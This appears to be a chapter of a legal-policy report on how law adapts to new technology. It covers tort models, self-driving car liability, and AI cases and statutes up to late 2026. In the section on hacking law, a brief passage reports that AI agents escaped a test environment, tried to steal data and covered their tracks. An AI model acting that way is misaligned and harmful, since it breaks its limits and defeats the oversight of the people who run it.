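If Congress is now overriding courts less often, more old law will survive by default. But old rules also lasted when Congress overrode courts more often, because some were flexible enough to cover the new technology and businesses adapted to others.

### Why old rules survive

Laws written as broad standards need the least revision. Fair use isn't limited to particular technologies, so courts could apply it to photocopiers and video recorders without waiting for Congress, and negligence covered careless drivers as soon as there were cars. The Radio Act of 1912, by contrast, left Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, with a few specific powers that were no use once hundreds of stations wanted the same frequencies.

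When no existing rule quite fits, judges can borrow one by analogy. Justice Stevens took his test for video recorders from patent law, and the Supreme Court still used it in 2026 to decide whether an internet provider had to pay for its customers' piracy.

Passing a statute is hard even when few people object. The House voted 419–0 to require warrants for old email, but the Senate never passed the bill. A bill has to get through every stage to become law, so people who prefer the old rule can keep it by blocking the bill at any one of them.

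Businesses can also make an awkward rule tolerable. The Copyright Clearance Center sold companies permission to photocopy years before a court ruled that they needed it. The fault rule for car accidents survived partly because insurance adjusters paid most small claims without looking hard at who was careless, which left drivers and victims with less reason to demand a no-fault law.

Sometimes a company changes its product instead. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers, and Google moved location records onto users' phones.

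### The case for leaving the law alone

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that old law should usually be kept. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it, and then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, first hailed printing as a "divine art" and later feared it would undermine the Church's authority. Dickinson accepts that new statutes are sometimes sensible, but thinks they should be "rare, modest, and general", because the law of accidents, contracts and crime already covers most of the harm a new technology can do.

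His first reason is that legislators can't see far enough ahead. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge needed to write a detailed rule is scattered among many people and keeps changing, so a legislature ends up writing fixed rules before anyone has settled which questions they should answer. Several of the 22 pairs support this. For example, Congress wrote an elaborate act for digital audio tape, which the public never adopted, and the act's definition of a recorder left out the computers people used instead.

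Dickinson also expects large companies to capture the rules meant to restrain them. A company with billions at stake will work much harder to shape a bill than millions of consumers who each stand to lose a little. Even a rule the big companies dislike can help them if small rivals can't afford to comply. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that requires social media services to verify their users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

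Finally, he argues that a rule tailored to one technology can end up less adaptable than the general law it replaced, because regulations are hard to update. American agencies have to go through so many procedures to change a regulation, and face so many legal challenges afterwards, that they often issue informal guidance instead, which gives the public less say.

Legislatures or officials made new rules in 16 of the 22 disputes, and courts alone settled the other six, so this advice was seldom taken. The count doesn't show whether the new rules were needed. In some of the 16 disputes, they probably did little that courts could not have done, as with the statutes on electronic signatures. Radio is much harder to explain that way, since the general law had produced only a temporary order from one Chicago judge while stations drowned each other out.

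Dickinson's complaints about legislatures also apply, at least in part, to courts. The justices who decided *Olmstead* did not foresee what the telephone would become, and their ruling stood for 39 years. If Morton Horwitz is even partly right about the railways, an industry can benefit from judge-made law without lobbying.

### What waiting costs

Leaving the law to courts means relying on whichever cases arrive first. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at how accident law took in cars, aircraft, broadcasting and Tasers. He found that the first lawsuits over an invention may differ from later ones, yet the rules they produce are surprisingly persistent. Courts may also decide those early cases by analogies based on similarity of form, which become less apt over time. The piano roll ruling is an example, since some courts later applied it to software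 stored in chips.

Lawyers are already offering courts analogies for self-driving cars, including elevators, aircraft autopilots and human drivers. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues for comparing them to horses, which can also perceive and interpret the world around them. The analogy courts choose could affect how much drivers and manufacturers each have to pay, possibly for a long time.

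Graham's other three themes concern who sues and what they can prove. It can be difficult to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it. Early adopters may find it harder to identify and win a claim than the ordinary customers who come later. And when victims and their lawyers don't know whether they have a case, they may bring very few lawsuits for years. Rabin suspected this happened with nineteenth-century saws and ladders. This is a problem for anyone who wants courts to adapt the law gradually, because courts can't do so unless people sue.

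Injured people bear the losses until the law changes. The first lasting workers' compensation laws came 69 years after *Farwell*. The rule that defeated many workers' claims in the meantime was itself common law, which judges had built up case by case, the method Dickinson recommends.

Accident law also assumes that whoever causes the harm can pay for it. In 1929 most drivers had no insurance, so a victim could win in court and collect nothing. Reactor operators could buy $60 million of cover against an accident that might do $7 billion of damage. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent accidents whose damages would exceed that. Courts can't fix this after the accident. A legislature has to require insurance or set up a fund beforehand, though the law it passes doesn't have to be specific to one technology.

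### Gifford's four factors

Gifford tried to explain what accident law does when technology changes, whereas Dickinson and his critics mostly argue about what the law should do. He used the history of railways, factories, cars and mass-produced goods to build a model in which four factors determine whether negligence, strict liability or no-fault compensation applies. Under both strict liability and no-fault, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. A court can award full damages under strict liability, but under a no-fault scheme an agency usually pays limited benefits, which typically exclude pain and suffering.

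| Factor | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|
| How often the technology injures people | Either way: more victims want payment, but businesses face more claims |
| How severe the injuries are | Either way, for the same reasons |
| How hard it is to prove a claim | Away from negligence: towards strict liability if claims are large, and towards no-fault if they are small compared with the trouble of proving them |
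| How useful society thinks the technology is | Towards requiring proof of fault, or towards limiting damages |

Together, the first two factors determine the total that businesses can expect to pay, which Gifford calls aggregate liability exposure. This total is the number of paid claims multiplied by their average size. Difficulty of proof also affects it by reducing the number of claims that succeed.

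Three of the factors resemble a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947 for deciding whether someone had been careless. Under Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L* (*B* < *PL*). Gifford applies the same considerations to a whole technology instead of one person's conduct. He takes the remaining factor, difficulty of proof, from Justice Traynor's opinion about the exploding Coca-Cola bottle.

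Railway injuries were numerous and severe, and victims had trouble proving their claims. Gifford thinks those three facts alone might have led courts to make compensation easier to win. Judges instead gave most weight to the usefulness of the new machines and adopted a negligence standard. Factory injuries raised much the same problems a few decades later, but legislatures chose no-fault compensation. Most payments for car accidents were modest compared with the trouble of proving fault, so some states passed no-fault laws and claims in the rest were routinely settled. Strict liability for manufacturing defects arose because it was hard to prove what had gone wrong in a distant factory, and a claim could be large enough to be worth taking to court.

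The comparison between railways and factories exposes a weakness in the model. Similar facts led to opposite rules because judges and legislators weighed them differently, and Gifford concedes that this weighing is "inherently a political choice". He also explains that employers supported workers' compensation because they feared losing their defences in court, which reflects bargaining power rather than a property of machines. The model is a good checklist, but a forecaster would also need to know how much weight each factor will get, and that depends on the politics of the day.

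Nuclear power is a fairer test, because Gifford did not build the model on it. Serious accidents were very unlikely but could be enormous. Claims would be difficult to prove, since radiation can cause a cancer that appears years later and looks like any other. Congress also thought the technology extremely useful. Under the model, large claims that are hard to prove favor strict liability, while high social utility favors a limit on damages. Congress built a similar scheme, which capped damages and barred defendants from arguing that they had taken reasonable care.

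Still, the model leaves out the reason Congress acted. The manufacturers refused to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and multiplying frequency by average severity hides that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the $7 billion accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening at a given reactor each year. It would add $7,000 a year to expected liability, which any power company could afford. The order of events also fits the model poorly. Congress capped liability in 1957, which protected the industry, but only helped victims prove their claims in 1966.

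### Forecasts about self-driving cars

Gifford used his model to predict how the law would treat self-driving cars. If everyone used them, he expected accidents to fall by 90% or more, though the remaining ones might be worse because the cars would travel faster and closer together. Drivers would no longer be in control, so most liability would move to manufacturers. Victims might have to work out whether the fault lay in one car's software, another car's sensors or the roadside equipment. He concluded that the law would probably stop requiring proof of who caused a crash, and that manufacturers and infrastructure operators would pay into a common pool, a change he saw as the next revolution in accident law.

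In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin (2019) proposed a national fund that would pay for bodily injuries without proof of a defect. They took workers' compensation as their precedent. Manufacturers would finance the fund through levies, and it would replace ordinary lawsuits over those injuries only once automated vehicles made up 25% of all registered vehicles.

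In *Commuting to Mars*, Ryan Calo (2019), who studies law and robotics, called the plan sensible but doubted that anyone knew enough to design it. In the 1990s, he noted, the Department of Transportation expected the intelligence to be in the road, with cars following virtual rails. It funded a successful demonstration in 1997, but the technology then developed differently. Calo expected technology companies or cities to run fleets of driverless cars, whereas the plan repeatedly assumed that individuals would own them. He preferred to let the states experiment, as they had with workers' compensation.

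Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *The Future is Almost Here*, replied that waiting was also a choice, because existing product liability law would apply by default. They thought courts would struggle to assign responsibility for a brake failure, which could involve one company's software and another's hardware. Google could pay the levy if it turned out to matter more than Ford. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, disagreed, arguing that the expected flood of injury claims did not justify a federal law displacing ordinary lawsuits.

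As of late 2026 the United States has no such fund, and people injured by these cars still rely on ordinary accident law. In one case, a Tesla on Autopilot, which requires the driver to pay attention, killed a woman while the driver was reaching for his phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company, most of it punitive damages. Splitting blame like this is standard in accident cases. Tesla has settled other claims, including one over a fatal 2023 crash (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and another over a death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements set no precedent, so they leave the law largely unchanged.

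Most of the new legislation concerns safety. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on Texas's new law in June, after one of Waymo's driverless taxis had driven into floodwater. In Virginia, advisers to a state work group have recommended permits in several stages, though the group is also considering liability (Cline, *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns*, 2026).

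Federal proposals have a similar emphasis. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), a version of the SELF DRIVE Act, would require manufacturers to set out evidence that their systems are safe and to report serious crashes. Its sections cover safety, testing and security, not compensation. House members advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In September, the U.S. Department of Transportation was still promising the first federal standards for how competently these vehicles drive (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

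Under current law, a manufacturer that meets federal safety standards can still face a common-law suit. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (Mast, 2026) would bar suits that blame a company for not exceeding those standards. It would remove a ground for suing without giving victims a fund in return, so it looks more like the rise of negligence law than like workers' compensation.

Britain has done more of what Gifford and the others expected. Under a 2018 act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to pay the victim, and no one has to prove carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This would be a grade 3, because it is a dedicated liability rule that supplements ordinary accident law. On liability alone, the American pair would currently be a 0, or perhaps a 2 in states such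 as Texas that have passed statutes on who counts as a vehicle's operator.

In the United States, Calo's caution has so far held up better than Gifford's forecast, and Calo was also right about fleets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs its own driverless taxis. This makes claims easier than Gifford feared, because a single company designed the driving system, operates the car and holds the recordings of the crash. Gifford had acknowledged that if cars carried data recorders, proving liability might not be much harder than it was when he wrote. His model therefore supports a new regime less strongly than his forecast did.

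But it is too early to call the other forecasts wrong. Gifford repeated the industry's expectation that fully autonomous cars would be widely available to consumers by 2021, which did not happen. Abraham and Rabin's condition is even further off. Their fund would not start until roughly 70 million of the more than 280 million vehicles in the United States were autonomous, and a Waymo recall in 2026 covered about 3,500.

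Gifford expected lawyers who represent accident victims to fight any no-fault scheme fiercely, since car crashes are their main business. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, accuses the same lawyers of being the biggest obstacle to driverless cars themselves. His article is an opinion column in a conservative newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what is holding the cars back. Still, lawyers who defeated no-fault insurance in most states are unlikely to welcome it now.

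### Conditions for a rewrite

The cases suggest some conditions that make a structural rewrite more likely, on the broad definition. This is a hypothesis fitted to few cases:

- The industry can't operate, or can't get insurance, under the old rule. This was true of radio and nuclear power.
- A narrow exception would not solve the problem. Congress could open the sky to airliners by exempting high flights from trespass, but no exemption would have stopped radio stations from interfering with each other.
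- The remedy needs something that courts can't create, such as a licensing agency or a compensation fund.
- The groups strong enough to block a new statute want one, or at least don't resist it. Employers and unions reached this point on workers' compensation by 1911, whereas opposition from trial lawyers helped to keep no-fault car insurance to a minority of states.

Two of the four replacements fit the list badly. Judges introduced negligence during the railway age without any statute, and a narrow exception could have undone the Prodigy ruling on users' posts. The list was also drawn from the same pairs it describes, so its fit with those pairs doesn't test it. Self-driving cars could provide a test. Their makers can operate and insure themselves under existing law, courts can award damages, and trial lawyers would resist a compensation fund. If Congress created a fund anyway while all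 of that remained true, the list would be wrong about the first new case used to test it.

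## What have courts and legislatures done about AI so far?

AI has raised legal questions beyond self-driving cars. American courts have also ruled on copied training data, on whether a program can be an author, and on a chatbot that a mother blamed for her son's death. Legislatures have passed statutes that apply to the companies building the most powerful models. Most of these matters are unfinished, so the grades here are provisional and assume that nothing more happens after early December 2026. They are not included in the count of 22 pairs.

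### A legal search engine and its training data

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which summarise single points of law and appear above each court opinion in the database. Nobody owns the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Its AI needed examples of good and bad answers to learn from, so a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

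Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed its service the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the District of Delaware, at first left the main questions to a jury, but in February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He let Ross appeal at once because he thought that whether the headnotes were original and whether the copying was fair use were both "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

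On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, issued the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the case appeared to concern the future of legal technology but was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

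The court first held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright, because an editor had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to word it. It then went through the four fair use factors. Under the first, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning it has a different purpose or character from the original. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to anyone. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative at best".

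Ross relied on two lines of earlier cases. In the first, courts had let Google scan whole libraries to make books searchable. The Third Circuit answered that Google's tool served a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them, whereas Ross wanted to take Westlaw's customers. In the second, courts had let programmers copy software when they needed to in order to make their own programs work with it. Ross didn't need to copy anything, since its contractor could have written the questions from the free opinions. The court wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

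The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. Ross pointed out that it had copied well under 1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had taken more than it needed. The effect on the market counted clearly against Ross, because it had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

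### What critics made of the ruling

Authors Alliance, which usually defends fair use, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the wording would in effect protect the idea. A headnote must state one point of law accurately, stay close to the judge's language and usually fit into 800 characters, which leaves an editor little choice of wording. But the objection is weaker for these 2,243 headnotes. The trial court chose them partly because their wording differed so much from the opinions they summarised, so there was evidently more than one way to state each point.

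Before the ruling, the group had also argued in its *Amicus Brief* (2025) that copying a work to extract facts and ideas is highly transformative if the original never appears in the output. The Third Circuit seemed sympathetic to a related argument in April 2026, when it held that a website was probably entitled to republish copyrighted building standards that governments had adopted as law. Ross relied on that decision, but the website was telling people what the law was, and the owner of the standards had not proved that it lost business. Ross conceded at the hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

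Copyright owners object to reading the ruling narrowly. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) thinks its reasoning threatens the makers of chatbots. The court had stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI and wrote nothing of its own. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, goes furthest, claiming that training is no longer fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, resting on Ross's plan to compete directly with Westlaw by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

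### Chatbots and books

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already ruled on chatbot training, and they disagreed about why it might be unfair. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use, whatever it did with the copies later.

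Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated books, with damages of up to $150,000 per book. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, and Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. Anthropic was paying for the piracy, having already won on training, so Mills is misleading in calling the sum a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material.

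Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the 13 authors who sued had offered no useful evidence of harm to their sales. He thought that training would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with books that compete with the originals even if none of them copies a sentence. Alsup had compared this theory, known as market dilution, to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because a teacher can't produce millions of competing books.

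The next major test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In October 2026, the law professor Matthew Sag proposed a brief to the court, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which argues that training is highly transformative and that courts should judge it by what a model produces under realistic conditions. He calls market dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual copyrights are poorly suited to address, and thinks licensing content at internet scale is impossible. But he concedes that some indirect competition from a model's output might count as harm, and that it might matter whether a company obtained its copies lawfully.

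Rights holders had argued nearly the opposite in *Ross*. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity's *Amicus Brief* argued that a market in training data already existed and that unlicensed copying undermined it. Publishers made the same kind of argument about photocopying fees in *Texaco*, and it carries the same risk of circularity here.

AI training and fair use gets a provisional 0 (Applied), because every court so far has used the existing four factors. The outcomes have still been hard to predict. Bibas reached opposite conclusions under the same test, and Alsup and Chhabria disagreed in rulings issued within a week of each other. If appeal courts accept the market dilution theory, the grade would probably rise to 1, because copyright has not usually protected authors from competition by works that don't resemble theirs.

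### Programs as authors and persons

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It pointed out that the act ties the length of most copyrights to the author's lifetime, lets an author's family inherit rights and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which makes sense for a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Another appeals court had held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act.

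This pair also scores 0. Thaler gave up any claim that he was the author, which made the case unusually simple. People who use AI to help make a picture or a novel still have to show that enough of it is their own work, and courts may yet have to change the rule to decide how much is enough.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, generally alongside animals, rivers or other parts of nature. The states thereby ruled out giving AI systems rights or duties of their own before any court had to decide the question. The grade is 0 even though legislatures acted, because AI systems were not legal persons before these laws either.

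### Chatbots as products

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, on product liability and other claims. The company argued that the app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

Product liability has traditionally covered objects, not ideas. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom because a field guide called it safe will usually lose a product liability suit against the publisher, though he could sue if a physical defect in the book injured him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway applied this distinction to a chatbot app. She allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.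 She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling only let the case continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the decision. Other families have sued on similar grounds, including Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of helping a gunman carry out a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he wants a new law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes.

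Other proposals would settle by statute whether AI is a product. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do the same for AI systems generally. It would let federal and state attorneys general and private citizens sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. The act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

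None of these bills is law. Chatbots and product liability get a provisional 0, because Conway used an existing distinction and a single trial judge can't change Florida's rule. If higher courts agree with her, a 1 would be reasonable, since many lawyers had assumed that software was not a product. The AI LEAD Act would raise the score to 3 if enacted.

### Agents that break into computers

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

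The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly punishes people who break in knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent breaks in without being told to, prosecutors may not find a person with the necessary state of mind. The law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and said that state accident law and the federal ban on unfair trade practices could both support lawsuits. He then urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. His testimony supports both keeping the old civil law and changing it. Courts have room under civil law to decide that a company was careless, but they would be rewriting the hacking statute if they convicted someone without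 the intent it requires.

Hawley, who chaired the hearing, compared agents to any other product that a company makes recklessly. He and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the 1986 statute. As 葉 describes it, people who operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. "Should have known" is a standard from negligence law, but under this bill it could lead to a prison sentence.

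The bill's prospects are uncertain. Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing mostly talked about competition with China. The day before, AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that President Donald Trump called "morally binding". Hawley also has a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. The two were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

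Hacking law as applied to AI agents scores 0 for now because neither Congress nor the courts have changed the rule. The Hawley–Murphy bill would raise the score to 2 by adding new duties within the existing statute.

### Statutes for frontier developers

The American statutes that look most like a new legal regime apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most powerful models. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause in training such models and for new regulators dedicated to AI. At the time, apart from export controls and a few other special rules, no law set requirements for these companies to meet before releasing a model. After release, they were liable under general law for any harm the model caused.

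California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit each year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in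 2028.

Developers' freedom to release frontier models without special safety duties gets a provisional 3 (Supplemented), because three states have dedicated statutes and ordinary accident law still applies alongside them. Nearly every large American developer does business in all three states, so the statutes reach almost the whole industry, which Michigan's no-fault law never did. For that reason, unlike the earlier grade for cars, this one doesn't follow what most states have done. That approach would suggest a 0, since three states are a small minority.

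Congress has passed much less. Its main statute on the harms of generative AI, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The act would score a 3 if it counted as an AI matter, though it also covers real photographs. A companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of explicit AI fakes sue the people responsible. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

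### Europe

The European Union has done more than any American state. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It imposes detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Fines for banned uses can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

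The AI Act's most burdensome duties, those for high-risk systems, have yet to start. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, and that ban began to apply on December 2. The Act still scores a 3 because its bans and its rules for general-purpose models are in force, while data protection, consumer and discrimination law continue to apply. The delay gives some support to Dickinson's complaint about legislating too early, since the EU wrote the high-risk rules years before companies had to follow them and then decided that companies weren't ready.

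The EU has adapted an existing law to cover compensation for harm from AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped victims prove fault, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did. Governments couldn't agree on it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. The EU instead revised its general directive on defective products, which dates from 1985. The new version expressly covers software, including AI, and lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. This is a 2 (Amended) because the basic rule is unchanged: a producer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the victim can't prove fault.

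### Can Washington switch the state laws off?

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pre-empt state AI laws, without success. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that lawmakers were circulating new pre-emption language that November. The next month Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

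In June 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a more serious compromise, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours.

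State AI laws remain in force. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. EPIC is right about executive orders, which can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state statute on their own. Its claim about agencies is too broad, because they can sometimes override state law when Congress has given them the power.

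Pre-emption could raise or lower the American grade. A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement would return frontier developers to general law and lower the grade to 0. The June draft would have suspended one set of special rules and replaced it with a federal set, so the grade would have stayed at 3.

### A rewrite, or an extra layer?

| Matter and old rule | What is law now | What is only proposed | Provisional grade |
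|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and fair use | *Ross*; conflicting trial rulings on chatbots | None covered here | 0 |
| AI authorship and the human author | *Thaler* | None covered here | 0 |
| AI systems and legal personhood | State laws that deny it | None covered here | 0 |
| Chatbots and product liability | *Garcia*, a preliminary ruling | AI LEAD Act, CLAIM Act, New Jersey bill | 0 |
| AI agents and hacking law | The 1986 statute | AI Agent Accountability Act | 0 |
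| Frontier models and freedom to release | SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 | Federal testing, audits and pre-emption | 3 |
| EU: AI systems and general regulation | AI Act, with high-risk duties postponed | None covered here | 3 |
| EU: software and product liability | Revised directive | The fault-based directive is withdrawn | 2 |

None of the six American matters counts as a structural rewrite on the strict definition, and one does on the broad definition. In the historical table, 4 of the 22 entries met the strict definition and 10 met the broad one. Most of the difference probably comes from timing rather than from AI being unusually easy for the law to absorb. Ross's case began in 2020, and Garcia sued Character Technologies only about two years ago, while the median historical pair took seven years to settle. Player pianos, cable television and wiretaps would also have scored 0 if graded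 early, because legislatures changed the result only later.

The early settlements in the historical table look quite different from AI's. Nine of the 22 pairs settled within five years, and six of those nine ended at grade 3 or higher. If AI followed that pattern, its fast-moving matters would produce new regimes, and the slow ones would stay with the courts for now. Frontier safety fits, since the first statute came about two and a half years after the open letter, but one matter is too few to establish a pattern.

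People who think a rewrite is under way can point to the about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025, by Leake & Andersson's count. They can also argue that judging each rule separately misses a change in how the law works. General accident law applies after someone gets hurt, but the frontier statutes and the AI Act require companies to plan for harm, report it and, in Illinois, submit to auditors before anyone sues. Aviation law changed in a similar way in 1926. Small statutes can also add up, as the state laws limiting employers' defences did before workers' compensation.

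The new statutes arguably supplement existing law, since they have displaced almost no old doctrine. A parent can still sue a chatbot company under ordinary product law, and a publisher can still sue a developer under the Copyright Act. Most of the frontier duties concern disclosure. The personhood laws are meant to keep the law as it is, so counting them as new statutes would overstate how much has changed. The EU has delayed its strictest rules and dropped its special directive on fault, and most of the boldest American proposals are still bills.

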